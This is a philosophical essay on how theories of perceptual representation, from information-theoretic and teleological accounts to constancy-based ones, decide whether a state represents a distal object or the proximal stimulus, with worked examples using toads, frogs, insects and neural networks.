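They leave "structure" open but suggest defining it by similarity. The structure of pure blue would be its place in the pattern of resemblances among colors, and the structure of a brain state would be its place among other brain states. One way to measure the match is to pair each state with a color and find the largest difference between the corresponding similarities, with a smaller difference meaning a closer match. Suppose the states paired with blue and purple have a similarity of 0.8, those for blue and green 0.5, and those for purple and green 0.4. If the colors themselves have similarities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the largest difference is 0.1.

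According to the theory, Mabel and Maxwell differ because their inner states do, and Swampy sees no colors because it doesn't track any. The theory also explains how people could see a shade for the first time. Chemists recently made a pigment that appears to have a blue not found in nature, so nobody's ancestors could have evolved a state for tracking it. On this theory, a state that tracks blue in general can present the new shade if its structure fits.

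The theory also predicts that people often misrepresent specific shades, since the shade that fits the brain state may not be the one on the object. Dalbey and Saad count this in its favor, because two people who disagree about pure blue can't both be right. Such errors are less likely for shape. An animal that treated round things as triangular would probably not survive, whereas exaggerating the difference between two similar shades could help an animal avoid poisonous fruit.

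The theory needs colors to resemble one another in roughly the way brain states do, but Pautz's evidence suggests that reflectances don't. Dalbey and Saad leave the nature of color open and acknowledge that accounts that treat colors as basic qualities may explain color structure more easily. But those accounts add something to the physical description of surfaces.

The theory also relies on tracking, which it doesn't fully define, so the distality problem remains. Ruth's state varies with the light reaching her eye as well as with the color of the berry. If the general quality it tracked were light at the eye, inner structure would pick out a specific kind of light, not a shade of blue. So something other than inner structure must determine which general quality her state tracks.

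### Symmetry and Newman's objection

A bolder theory would drop tracking. The neurophenomenal structuralism of *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness* individuates experiences by how similar they are to one another, so an experience of red is the one with a certain place in the whole pattern of similarities. If inner states had the same pattern, one might hope to work out the character of each experience from its place alone.

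A pattern of differences can't fix sensory character if the pattern is symmetrical. Suppose hues are evenly spaced around a circle, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 90, green at 180 and blue at 270, and the difference between two hues is the shorter angle between them. Turning the circle by 90 degrees moves red to yellow's place, yellow to green's, and so on, but every difference stays the same. For example, red and blue are 90 degrees apart, and so are yellow and red, whose places they move to. A description of the differences alone therefore fits yellow as well as it fits red.

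Real colors are less regular. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so rotating the circle would not preserve every relation between them. Dalbey and Saad doubt that any sensory qualities in our world, or in worlds with similar laws, form a symmetrical space. They suggest that if two shades did fit a state equally well, the subject might experience both, or color in general without a specific shade.

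An asymmetrical pattern still faces an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that perception reveals only the structure of the physical world. Suppose the inner state for blue is closer to the state for purple than to the state for green. We can pair a spoon, a coin and a stamp with the states for blue, purple and green, in that order, and define "nearness" so that it holds among the objects exactly as closeness holds among the states. By this definition, the spoon is nearer to the coin than to the stamp, and the objects have the same structure as the color states. The method works for any collection with enough members, so if we know only that some relation or other gives two collections the same structure, we know almost nothing about them except how many members they have.

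The usual remedy is to count only relations that matter independently of the comparison. Dalbey and Saad do this when they restrict structure to resemblance, since a spoon doesn't resemble a coin just because someone defines "nearness" that way. But specifying which relations count gives up on bare structure. There are also many ways to measure similarity between two patterns of activity across the many units of a brain area or network layer. A match with color is more impressive if researchers chose the measure in advance, or if the system itself depends on that kind of similarity when it classifies things.

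### A system without contact with colors

Suppose an artificial system has inner states that are similar to and different from one another in the same pattern as human color states, but colored things have never affected it, even indirectly. (A language model with such states would not be a clear example, because people who see colors wrote its training text.) A simple tracking theory predicts that the system has no color experience, since its states track no colors.

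Internalism makes no such prediction, but it doesn't imply that the system sees red either. It implies only that intrinsic duplicates have the same experiences, and a computer with a similar pattern of resemblances is far from a duplicate of a brain. Pautz reports that Block, who identifies experiences with brain states, thinks the relevant state probably includes a recurrent feedback loop and may involve connections between the cortex and the upper brain stem. Structuralists would give more weight to the pattern, but they would still need a reason to think the system has experiences at all.

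If the system did have an experience with the character of seeing red, Papineau would say that the experience didn't represent red things, because it didn't correlate with them. Mendelovici would say that something still seemed red to the system, and that the world might not be that way.

On Dalbey and Saad's theory, the system lacks color experience because it doesn't track color in general. If its states tracked sounds and could give rise to experience, their structure would instead select whichever sounds fitted best. But if limited contact with color led the states to track color in general, their existing structure could select shades that the system had never encountered.

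## Why do causal and informational theories struggle to choose the object?

A state that varies with a surface's color also varies with the light from that surface. If the light is the only route from the surface to the state, the state can't vary more closely with the surface than with the light. Measuring how closely it varies with each therefore can't show that it represents the surface rather than the light.

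### Bits about the light and bits about the surface

Mutual information measures how closely two things vary together. I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Call the surface S, the stimulus P and the inner state R. If S affects R only through P, then:

I(S;R) ≤ I(P;R)

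Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It holds because the surface can make a difference to the state only by making a difference to the stimulus. The gap between the two sides is what R would still reveal about P to someone who already knew S:

I(S;R) = I(P;R) − I(P;R | S)

The last quantity can be zero but never negative, so the surface can tie with the stimulus but can't beat it.

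The white and gray patches have reflectances of 1 and 0.5, and the light has an intensity of 6 or 3. If all four combinations are equally likely, the luminance is 6 a quarter of the time, 3 half the time and 1.5 a quarter of the time, so its uncertainty is 1.5 bits. A state that copies the luminance of one patch carries all 1.5 bits about luminance but only 0.5 bits about reflectance. This is because a luminance of 6 or 1.5 identifies the patch, while a luminance of 3 is equally likely with either. The remaining bit is the information the state carries about the lighting once the reflectance is known.

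The two patches could instead be side by side under one light, with the white patch equally likely to be on the left or the right. A state that registers which side is brighter carries 1 bit about where the white patch is. It also carries 1 bit about the stimulus, since it reveals only which luminance is higher. The amounts are equal, so they give no reason to prefer the surface over the stimulus.

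A state can carry more information about the surface than about the stimulus if the comparison leaves out part of the stimulus. The state that registers the brighter side carries 1 bit about the left patch's reflectance but only 0.5 bits about its luminance. This is consistent with the inequality, because the right patch's luminance also affects the state. But the ratio between the two luminances is also a fact about the stimulus, and if a theory admits that ratio as a candidate, the surface and the stimulus are tied again. The theory would need a reason to exclude ratios, and the measurements don't provide one.

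### Content at the wrong distance

Carrying information about something can't be enough to represent it, because a state carries information about far too many things. Artiga and Sebastián point out in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that activity in the eye's light-sensitive cells even raises the probability that the shops are open.

Several theorists therefore pick the single best candidate. Chris Eliasmith chooses the cause that has the strongest statistical dependence with the state across all stimulus conditions. On Marius Usher's theory, a state represents dogs if dogs make that state more probable than anything else does, and that state makes dogs more probable than any other state does. Robert Rupert uses only the first condition, which compares causes, and restricts it to natural kinds, such as biological species.

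Artiga and Sebastián object that the theory's best candidate for what a state represents will usually be too close to that state. Neuroscientists usually think the fusiform face area in the brain represents faces. Suppose some cells there fire strongly when a face is in view, and a face is the most likely thing to be in view when they fire. Certain cells in the thalamus, an earlier stage of visual processing, are also active whenever a face is in view. The face cells probably depend on this earlier activity at least as closely as they depend on faces, so the theory implies that they represent that activity. Ruling out brain states wouldn't help much, because the next candidate would be something that looks like a face, then the features by which people recognize such things, and so on toward the eye.

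Eliasmith rules out brain states by requiring that no computation inside the system relate the thing represented to the state that represents it. Artiga and Sebastián reply that many people define computations in terms of representations, so the rule may presuppose what the theory is supposed to explain. The rule also excludes too much, since some brain states represent other states of the brain or body, and it doesn't exclude light. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds has a similar weakness. If patterns of light or neural activity count as natural kinds, they remain candidates, and if they don't, his theory implies that nobody can represent them.

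Artiga and Sebastián make their claim about the face area plausible but don't prove it. Roche and Sober do prove something close to it. They consider theories that determine content only from causal relations and probabilities, and assume that the near cause screens off the far one, so that once we know whether a certain retinal pattern has occurred, learning whether a dog is present doesn't change the probability of the inner state. Let S now stand for the presence of a dog, P for the retinal pattern and R for the state. If each cause makes its effects more probable, it follows that:

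Pr(R | S) − Pr(R) = [Pr(R | P) − Pr(R)] × [Pr(P | S) − Pr(P)] / [1 − Pr(P)]

The fraction at the end is below 1 unless dogs always produce the pattern, so the dog raises the probability of the state by less than the pattern does. In one example that Roche and Sober construct, the state has a probability of 0.237 overall, 0.636 given the far cause and 0.993 given the near one. If a state represents whichever cause makes it most probable, it represents the near one. Roche and Sober show that theories based on the usual statistical measure of correlation, or on mutual information, also fail to single out the object.

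One simple theory, that a state represents whatever is most probable given the state, can single out the object. In the same example, the far cause has a probability of 0.676 given the state, against 0.632 for the near one. The far cause can be more probable when the state sometimes occurs without that particular retinal pattern. But the theory doesn't solve the disjunction problem. "Dog or distant fox" is always at least as probable as "dog", so "dog" is never the single most probable candidate. For the same reason, a long list of retinal patterns joined by "or" may be more probable than the dog.

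Roche and Sober also test 240 combinations of their basic theories, and none solves both problems. They find one measure that does, which compares the squares of probabilities. But they call it strange-looking, and it fails when both dogs and distant foxes make the state more probable, which is the normal case. They don't think this refutes the approach, since there are other measures to try, but their results make it unlikely that a natural measure of correlation will choose the object by itself.

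### What evolution selected the toad's eyes to do

Artiga and Sebastián suggest that biological function could help. A state might correlate best with something near the eye but have the function of representing something farther away. On the usual account, a trait's function is the effect for which evolution selected it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so their function is to pump, not to thump. Function can therefore distinguish between two things that always occur together.

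A heart's thumping is a side effect of its pumping, but an animal responds to an object by responding to the light from it. Dretske gives a similar example of ocean bacteria containing tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, which leads them down into low-oxygen sediment, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. The bacteria seem to have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but the magnets worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Both descriptions fit the history of selection, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

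The philosopher Karen Neander developed her theory around a better-studied animal, the toad. Certain toads have a group of midbrain cells, called T5(2) cells, whose activity usually leads the toad to hunt. Neander holds that a perceptual state represents whatever the visual system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. To find out which property of a worm the toad responds to, she considers objects that have only some of a worm's properties. A strip of cardboard that moved like a worm would activate the cells even though it isn't food, while food of a different shape would not. She concludes that the toad responds to the worm because it is small, elongated and moving along its long axis, and that the cells represent these properties, with "food" no part of their content.

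This settles which property of the worm matters, but not whether the toad represents the worm or something closer to it in the causal chain, such as light. The toad's visual system responds to the worm by responding to light, and to the light through activity in the retina. As Balthazar reports, Neander accepts that a system selected to do one thing by doing another was selected to do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives Neander's example of a gene that changes an antelope's hemoglobin. The change increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelope graze on higher ground, which improves its diet. Evolution selected the gene for all of these effects. So the toad's visual system has the function of responding to both worms and light, and without a further rule the T5(2) cells represent both.

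Neander's further rule uses the difference between means and ends. A perceptual state represents a feature C, and not a nearer link in the chain, if:

- evolution selected the system for producing the state in response to C; and
- if evolution also selected it for responding to the nearer link, this was because responding to the nearer link was a means to responding to C, and not the other way around.

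The toad responds to worm-shaped things by responding to light, not the other way around, so under the rule the object is the worm-shaped thing. Food explains why hunting such things was worthwhile, but it isn't the object under this rule, because the toad's visual system isn't sensitive to nutritional value and so can't have been selected for that sensitivity.

Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, describes an objection by Schulte. Suppose that an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and that toads evolved to snap only at the red ones because toads need potassium. Since the potassium causes the redness, the toad's visual system responds to potassium by responding to red, so Neander's rule implies that the toad sees the insect as rich in potassium. But Neander wanted perceptual states to represent visible features. Schulte's own solution relies on perceptual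 constancy. Garson thinks the potassium case concerns which property of the insect the toad represents, not how far away the represented thing is. That seems right, since redness and potassium both belong to the insect. The case shows that the rule can select a hidden property of an object over a visible one, but not that it selects the light reaching the eye over the object.

Mendelovici and Bourget (2020), in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, raise a different objection to Neander's theory. On their summary, her rule selects the most distal candidate, which for color is presumably reflectance. They deny that color experience represents reflectance, partly because of the mismatch in similarities that Pautz describes. Neander had a separate account for states whose similarities mirror those of the things they represent. This account was meant to explain how an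 animal could represent a shade its ancestors never saw. But she accepts that color states don't mirror reflectances, so the account can't apply to color, where it would be most useful.

Mendelovici and Bourget also question Neander's assumption that we can perceptually represent only what our senses normally respond to. She uses it to support her theory, but a critic of causal theories has no reason to accept it. They allow that she may have described what cognitive scientists mean by representation, but doubt that this is the aboutness people find in their own experiences. This doubt matters more than the potassium example for a representationalist about sensory character.

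The rule is also hard to apply to some artificial networks. Suppose that training plays the part of evolution, and that a network learns to fill in hidden patches of photographs. A state that responds to dogs does so by responding to pixels, but training rewarded the network only for producing the right pixel values. It would be odd to say that the network came to respond to pixels as a means to responding to dogs. If anything, responding to dogs was useful for predicting pixels. So the state might represent dogs under the summary of the rule, which selects the most distal candidate, but may not under Neander's fuller statement.

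### Looking at what the state is used for

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau argue that because functions are effects that evolution selected, a theory based on functions should look at what a state does, not at what causes it. Neander replies that responding can itself be a system's function. But Millikan's approach gives a different way to choose the object, by asking what must be true for the behavior guided by the state to succeed.

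Millikan distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer, the system that uses it. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the splash means danger. In a frog, the visual system is the producer and the system that controls the tongue is one of the consumers. Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped. On Millikan's theory, the visual system's state therefore means there is frog food at that place, whereas Neander would say it means something small, dark and moving.

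The patch example shows that use can favor the surface as what a state represents, even when information favors the light. Suppose an insect lands on a patch whenever the luminance is at least 3, and finds nectar on white patches but not on gray ones. In four equally likely cases, it lands three times and feeds twice. The state that makes it land carries about 0.81 bits of information about luminance but only 0.31 about reflectance. Yet luminance doesn't explain which landings yield nectar, because at a luminance of 3 the insect feeds if the patch is white but not if it is gray. On a use-based theory, the state therefore represents a white patch, and the insect is mistaken when it lands on gray in bright light.

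Now suppose the same state has a different use. Landing keeps the insect's body clock on time, which requires only that light of intensity 3 or more enter its eyes. A gray patch in bright light then serves as well as a white one in dim light. On the use-based theory, the state now represents the light, and landing on the gray patch is no mistake, even though the insect's eyes and the statistics are unchanged.

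Use can also explain errors that happen most of the time. Artiga and Sebastián discuss predators that avoid honeybees and are fooled by drone flies, which are harmless but look like bees. Suppose that either insect puts the predator's brain in a certain state 60 percent of the time, and that the insects it meets are 40 percent bees and 60 percent drone flies. When the state occurs, the insect is then more likely to be a drone fly than a bee. If the state meant "drone fly", it would be hard to explain why predators refuse a harmless meal. Avoidance helps the predator only when the insect is a bee, so on a use-based theory the state represents bees, or something dangerous. This also avoids the strange result that killing some bees could change what the predator represents.

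It is less clear whether Millikan's theory excludes the light. Light doesn't feed a frog, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a fly the frog can't detect doesn't feed it either. Past snaps succeeded only when light from the fly reached the eye, so perhaps the light belongs in the content too. Gravity and oxygen were also necessary, but Millikan excludes them by counting only conditions that vary with the state. The light varies very closely with the state, so this restriction doesn't exclude it.

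A better reply is to consider cases where the usual link between the light and the food is broken. A frog that snapped because of a stray pulse in its brain would still get a meal if a fly happened to be in the right place, whereas a frog that snapped at a film of a fly would not. So once the brain state has occurred, success depends on the food and no longer on the light. A critic could answer that the theory should explain why frogs in the past were fed so often, and that stray pulses had nothing to do with it. The reply works only if the theory has to explain why a snap succeeds, and not also why frogs tend to snap at the right time. That restriction seems reasonable, though a defender of Millikan would have to argue for it.

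Theories that base content on use may also take it too far from what an animal perceives. Paul Pietroski imagines color-blind creatures, the kimu, some of which inherit a mutation that puts them in a new brain state when they see something red. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill toward something red, such as the rising sun. The mutation spreads only because the climb happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the new state means that there are fewer predators this way, and the kimu don't represent red at all. Pietroski finds this implausible, partly because a kimu would walk into a crowd of predators if someone planted a red flag there. Millikan accepts the result. She thinks that what causes a state can differ from what it represents, since otherwise a tortoise could never represent something as food, which has no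 distinctive look. But Neander and Schulte argue that theories like hers fit poorly with vision science, which holds that the visual system represents visible features before hidden ones.

Nicholas Shea's theory combines use with information. Roughly, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it explains how the system succeeds at its tasks. The correlation needn't be the strongest available, so the data-processing inequality doesn't rule out distal content. The correlation also gives the state some connection to what it represents besides the resulting benefit. Because a system can acquire tasks by learning as well as by evolution, the theory extends more easily to artificial networks than one that relies on natural selection alone.

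For a network, though, much depends on how training measures success. A frog that snaps at a fly is fed only if the fly is there, but a network that fills in a hidden patch of a dog photograph is scored only on the missing pixels. It would get the same score if an artist had painted the same picture from imagination. Dogs may explain why photographs contain the patterns the network learned, but only indirectly, by having caused the pixels. On a use-based theory that counts only what success requires, the network would therefore represent pixels rather than dogs. A language model scored on the next token raises a similar question about text.

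A theorist who wants the network to represent dogs could extend the explanation back to the causes of those patterns. But then it is harder to say why the explanation of the insect's body clock should stop at the light, since gray and white patches helped produce that light too. The case that a network represents the object is stronger if the network controls something that can fail in the world. When a network guides a robot's hand toward a cup, predicting the pixels correctly doesn't help if the hand closes on a picture of a cup. If the robot learns from such failures, the cup explains its success much as food explains the frog's. If its visual network learned only from photographs and never changes afterward, a use-based theory also has to say whether the later grasping helps determine what the network represents, or only the training task does.

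## Does constancy show that the object is represented?

With constancy, many different stimuli produce the same response, but they all come from one kind of object. Paper, for example, looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room. The object therefore seems a better candidate than any single stimulus for what the response represents. Several philosophers have developed this idea into an answer to the distality problem.

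### Many stimuli, one response

Fred Dretske proposed an early version of this argument in 1986. He thought that nothing determines what his magnetic bacteria represent, because they have only one way of detecting low oxygen. But some animals have more than one way of detecting the same thing. Garson imagines a kangaroo rat that enters the same inner state whether it sees or hears a rattlesnake. The state can't represent the snake's image on the retina or the sound it makes, because the state occurs just as readily when either one is missing. The snake is the obvious thing that these occasions have in common.

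A rat may enter the same inner state whether it sees or hears a snake. Dretske saw that both cases involve a snake, but also either a snake image or a snake sound. The rat's state correlates with "snake image or snake sound" at least as closely as it does with snakes. Adding more senses only makes this list of alternatives longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if magnetotactic bacteria could also find sediment by sensing light, their inner state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light".

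Dretske's solution was to appeal to learning. Suppose the rat learns to associate a smell with snakes, and later some other sign, so that each also triggers the state. The list of triggers is finite at any given time, but it keeps changing, so there is no fixed list that the state has had the function of indicating all along. Garson thinks Dretske should have gone further and denied that the state ever represents a list, even for one rat on one day. The mechanism that evolved in these rats has the function of responding to whatever signs they learn, not to a particular list.

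One could still try a proximal description that covers every list, such as "some stimulus that the rat has learned to respond to in this way". But this would make too few errors possible. If the rat wrongly associates a harmless smell with snakes, the smell still fits the description, so the state would count as correct.

A more serious limitation is that Dretske's account requires learning. Many perceptual states seem to be innate, and this requirement would deny them definite distal content. It implies that a toad that never learned a new sign of worms could not represent worms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement by 1988.

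### Schulte adds naturalness and immediacy

Schulte's account could cover such toads. Like Neander, he appeals to what the visual system has the function of responding to, but he replaces her means-and-ends rule with an appeal to constancy. Balthazar quotes his example of an object 1 centimeter tall, which takes up 2 degrees at the toad's eye when it is far away and 32 degrees when it is very close. Those angles correspond to distances of about 29 and 1.7 centimeters. The toad's T5(2) cells respond in both cases, which share a small, elongated, moving object but no single retinal pattern. Schulte concludes that the toad's visual system has the function of responding to the object rather than to any particular type of retinal stimulation.

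The argument relies on what Balthazar calls the breadth requirement. A normal cause of a state is the kind of cause that gave the visual system its function. Something qualifies only if it was present every time the state arose in the cases that led evolution to favor the system. The object was present in all of those cases, but an angle of 2 degrees was not.

But a long enough disjunction of angles, such as "an angle of 2 degrees, or 3 degrees, or 4 degrees" and so on, also passes. Schulte therefore adds a naturalness condition, under which a state represents the most natural (least disjunctive) of its normal causes. If several causes are equally natural, an immediacy condition selects the nearest. In his potassium case, redness and potassium are equally natural, but redness is the more immediate cause, so the toad represents the insect as red.

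Garson makes three objections:

- Constancy is only one way for many stimuli to produce one response. It seems to work within a single sense, while Dretske's proposal also covers a snake that the rat either sees or hears. Schulte's argument for constancy supports the more general proposal equally well, so Garson finds the restriction unmotivated.
- The naturalness condition is ad hoc. Schulte adds it because his theory would otherwise allow the wrong contents, whereas Dretske only points out that some animals can learn new signs.
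- A theory of distal content doesn't need the immediacy condition, because the potassium case isn't a distality problem.

Schulte could answer the objection about restriction by saying he only wants to explain perceptual states. Garson considers this reply but prefers a more general theory, because it shows what different kinds of representation have in common. The complaint about naturalness seems only partly fair, because almost any theory, not just Schulte's, needs some reason to prefer "dog" to a disjunction like "dog or distant fox".

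Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that Garson's criticisms fail. He also argues that the Dretskean alternative faces two fundamental problems, an empirical problem and a problem of changing response functions. Judging by their names, the first may be that we don't know how many perceptual states can acquire new triggers as the rat's state does. The second may be that if learning changes what triggers a state, it may also change what the system has the function of responding to, and so might change the state's content.

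### Treating the brightest region as white

Balthazar's objection to Schulte concerns how constancy works. He supposes that the white and gray patches, with reflectances of 1 and 0.5, together fill the field of view. An early theory of color vision proposed a mechanism that treats the brightest region as white and judges everything else by comparison:

estimated reflectance = luminance of the region / highest luminance in view

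The table shows the result under three kinds of lighting.

| Lighting | Luminance of white patch | Luminance of gray patch | Estimate for white patch | Estimate for gray patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on both | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 on both | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 on white, 9 on gray | 3 | 4.5 | 0.67 | 1 |

When the light is even, both estimates are right and stay the same when the light halves. So the mechanism provides constancy under even light, as long as something in view is white. When more light falls on the gray patch, the mechanism treats that patch as white and the white one as light gray.

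Each time the mechanism correctly classifies a patch as white, the patch is white and the light from it is the brightest in view. The patch's luminance was 6 on one occasion and 3 on the other, so neither value meets the breadth requirement. "Being the brightest region" does meet it, and this is a property of the stimulus because it depends only on how one part of the incoming light compares with the rest. Balthazar concludes that responding to this property is as much the visual system's function as responding to whiteness, so the content is indeterminate.

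Uneven lighting also doesn't support the claim that the response represents whiteness. When the white patch is not the brightest region, the "white" response goes with the brightest region. Neander used a similar test, with cardboard, to decide that toads respond to a worm's shape and movement, not its food value. If her test applied here, it would favor the stimulus as the thing represented. But her test compares properties of a single event, and the patch and the light are at different links of the causal chain, so a defender of distal content could reasonably refuse to extend it to this case.

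Real visual systems probably use more complicated methods, but Balthazar thinks they face the same problem. Several well-known models of color constancy estimate surface color from a summary of the receptors' responses. Bayesian models combine all the information in those responses with assumptions about which surfaces and lights are likely. In either case, some feature of the stimulus stands in for the color.

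His point holds more generally. Suppose a response depends only on the present stimulus, and not on memory or random noise. Whenever the response occurs, the stimulus belongs to the set of stimuli that would produce that response. Constancy can therefore rule out simple proximal contents, such as a luminance of 3, but it can't rule out "some stimulus in the set". A theorist who wants to exclude that content needs another reason, and for Schulte that reason has to be naturalness.

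### Is the color of a surface more natural?

Schulte connects naturalness with not being disjunctive, and "being the brightest region" is not obviously a disjunction. Someone might call it less natural than whiteness because it is relational, since a region is brightest only in comparison with others. Balthazar replies that relations can be perfectly natural, citing distances in space and time as standard examples. He then uses the chemistry of color to argue that the surface's contribution is relational too.

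When light enters a surface, electrons in a layer usually only micrometers deep absorb some of it. An electron can absorb a photon only if the photon's energy matches the gap between the electron's present energy level and a vacant higher one. Balthazar imagines a material with gaps of 2.2 and 3.0 electronvolts. Visible light runs from about 1.8 to 3.1 electronvolts, so under white light the material absorbs light near both gap energies and reflects the rest, which gives the reflected light its color. An electron 2 electronvolts below a vacant level can absorb visible light, but another with the same energy can't if its only vacant level is 4 electronvolts higher. So the distal cause involves relations between energies, much as the stimulus involves relations between luminances.

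A defender of Schulte could instead appeal to reflectance, a disposition that a surface has regardless of what else is in view. But Balthazar points out that different surfaces have the same reflectance for very different physical reasons. Some absorb light through their electrons or the vibrations of their molecules, while others contain tiny structures that make light waves interfere with each other. Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis thought a property with such varied bases was relatively unnatural, while Jerry Fodor disagreed. Balthazar concludes that reflectance has no clear advantage over the property of being the brightest region.

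His chemical argument seems weaker than his two-patch case. Most everyday properties depend on relations among smaller parts. A worm's shape depends on how its parts are arranged, but that gives us little reason to think being elongated is an unnatural property. For Schulte, the question is how natural the surface property is compared with its stand-in, and the answer may vary with the mechanism. "The brightest region" is an unusually simple stand-in. Balthazar says that if someone doubts so crude a system represents anything, a more sophisticated one could replace it. But a system that allowed for shadows, depth and several lamps might need a very complicated stand-in. The stimuli that fit it might have little in common except that white surfaces usually cause them, in which case naturalness would favor the surface.

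Balthazar can answer that the realistic chemistry is also complicated, so there may be no agreed way to compare the two. A tie in naturalness would be bad for Schulte's account. Balthazar notes that the more immediate cause is the more proximal one, so the immediacy condition would then select the stimulus rather than the surface.

### Is the uneven case a mistake?

A natural reply to Balthazar is that only the distal reading explains why the uneven lighting causes a mistake. If the response represents a white surface, it is wrong when the gray patch triggers it. If it represents the brightest region, it is correct, because the gray patch's luminance is 4.5 and the white patch's is 3.

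This reply has some force for human experience. A person who saw the gray patch as white and then learned about the lamps would probably say the patch had looked lighter than it was. But the reply can't settle what states represent in general, because whether a state is mistaken depends on what it represents. Counting the response as a mistake already assumes the distal reading.

The proximal reading also allows some mistakes. Random activity in the system might produce the "white" response to the dimmer region, which would be an error even if the response represented the brightest region. So the possibility of error in general doesn't favor either reading.

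In a 2010 book, the philosopher Tyler Burge gives a more principled reason to count the uneven case as a mistake. As Adams and Maher explain in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, he holds that constancy is necessary and sufficient for perceptual representation. The light at the eye fits many scenes, and Burge thinks perceptual systems arrive at one of them through what he calls formation principles, lawlike processes that favor the causes most likely in normal surroundings. When someone walks around a square table, for example, its retinal image keeps changing shape, but tables rarely do, so the person sees one unchanging table. Misrepresentation occurs when conditions are abnormal and the favored cause isn't the actual one. Uneven lighting on the two patches could be such a condition.

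Burge doesn't base accuracy on usefulness, because a fast but inaccurate sense may help an animal more than a slow, accurate one. He agrees that perceptual states have biological functions but thinks functions alone can't explain when a state is accurate. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, argues that a theory based on functions can incorporate some of Burge's insights, and doubts that Burge's alternative is coherent.

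Burge's explanation would help only if the mechanism favors a distal cause, which is the point in dispute. We can describe the mechanism as finding white surfaces on the assumption that the light is even, or simply as finding the brightest region. Burge also thinks constancy separates appearance from reality because it separates retinal images from outer objects. Adams and Maher deny that retinal images are appearances, since they are as real as tables and Burge himself doesn't think they represent anything. Burge treats shivering as a mere response, though it has the function of indicating a drop in body temperature and can occur without one. Adams and Maher think that if shivering doesn't represent anything, a more distant cause isn't enough to make a response a representation.

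Adams and Maher also object that constancy is often incomplete. Size constancy mechanisms regularly overestimate or underestimate sizes, and Adams and Maher think these mechanisms can't correct themselves. In their view, a system is answerable to a standard of accuracy in its own right only if it can change its behavior when it fails to meet that standard. A window that ought to be shut can't shut itself, so it meets the standard only with someone else's help. Vervet monkeys might satisfy this condition, since there is some evidence, which Adams and Maher treat cautiously, that adults punish infants for false alarm calls. Constancy mechanisms could therefore contribute to representation as parts of a larger system.

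This requirement seems too strong for perception in general, because an animal could plausibly misperceive something even if it couldn't learn from the error. Still, correction can be evidence about content. Suppose the nectar-seeking insect now lands on whatever its visual system treats as white. Under uneven light, it lands on the gray patch and finds nothing. If it later takes the lighting into account before landing, that correction makes sense as a response to having been wrong about the patch. On the brightest-region reading, the insect had nothing to correct, since the gray patch really was the brightest region.

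### Constancy that no ancestor used

Balthazar also describes creatures that have a capacity for constancy but never used it while they were evolving. Suppose their ancestors lived under a permanently overcast sky, where the light always had an intensity of 6, so white patches always had a luminance of 6. The ancestors' visual system could have kept its response to white steady in other lighting, but it never needed to. When the sky clears much later and the light starts to vary, their descendants respond correctly to white patches in light of intensity 3.

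On Schulte's theory, the descendants' success doesn't affect what the response represents if the system acquired its function under the overcast sky. A luminance of 6 and a white patch were both present every time the response helped the ancestors, so both pass the breadth requirement. A luminance of 6 isn't disjunctive either, so naturalness may not exclude it. The descendants might behave exactly like creatures whose ancestors lived in changing light, but the theory wouldn't give the descendants' states the same definite content.

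Balthazar considers this a minor objection, and thinks Schulte could either revise the theory or accept the result. One possible revision is to say that recent selection determines functions, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith. After enough generations in varying light, constancy would help explain why the visual system persists, and the response could come to represent white surfaces. Its content would then change even if nothing in the creatures' brains did. That may seem odd, but theories based on history already allow identical inner states to differ in content.

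Adams and Maher raise a similar difficulty for Burge using a sphere, whose retinal image doesn't vary with the viewer's line of sight. It would be strange if this prevented people from representing the shape of a sphere when they can represent the shape of a cube. Burge could reply that the same mechanism handles both, and that varied experience with other shapes is enough for people to represent the sphere's. This reply wouldn't work for the creatures under the overcast sky, because their ancestors never experienced varying light on any surface.

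### Evidence for distal content

No record of when a response occurs can rule out every proximal content. But evidence can rule out particular proximal contents, and it can show that the object gives a better account of how the system developed and why it succeeds. Six tests follow from the cases above:

1. **Does the response stay the same when only the stimulation changes?** It should be the same for the white patch at luminances of 6 and 3. If so, it doesn't represent one particular luminance.
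2. **Does the response change when the object changes but the stimulation at that spot doesn't?** White in dim light and gray in bright light, both at a luminance of 3, should produce different responses when the surroundings reveal the lighting. Without this test, a system that called everything white would seem to have perfect constancy.
3. **Does the response follow the object when the likely stand-ins don't?** A researcher should identify the simplest features of the stimulus that could explain the results so far, then create scenes in which those features mislead. Uneven lighting does this for the brightest region. The scene must contain some other clue to the lighting, such as a visible shadow, because no system can recover information it never receives.
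4. **Can different kinds of evidence produce the same response?** Dretske's rat enters the same state whether it sees or hears a snake. Every independent kind of evidence makes the proximal description more disjunctive, and the case is stronger if the system can learn new kinds.
5. **Does success depend on the object, and can failure lead to correction?** The insect needs a patch with nectar. If it adjusts after landing on a bright gray patch, the patch explains the adjustment better than the luminance does.
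6. **Did the relevant conditions shape the response?** Constancy that appears only in later tests counts for less on theories that base content on history.

Tests 1 to 3 concern how closely the response correlates with the object, and passing them rules out all but the more complicated proximal contents. Test 4 matters most to someone who, like Schulte, prefers natural contents to disjunctive ones. Tests 5 and 6 rely on the idea that use or history helps determine content, so they would not persuade someone who rejects that idea.

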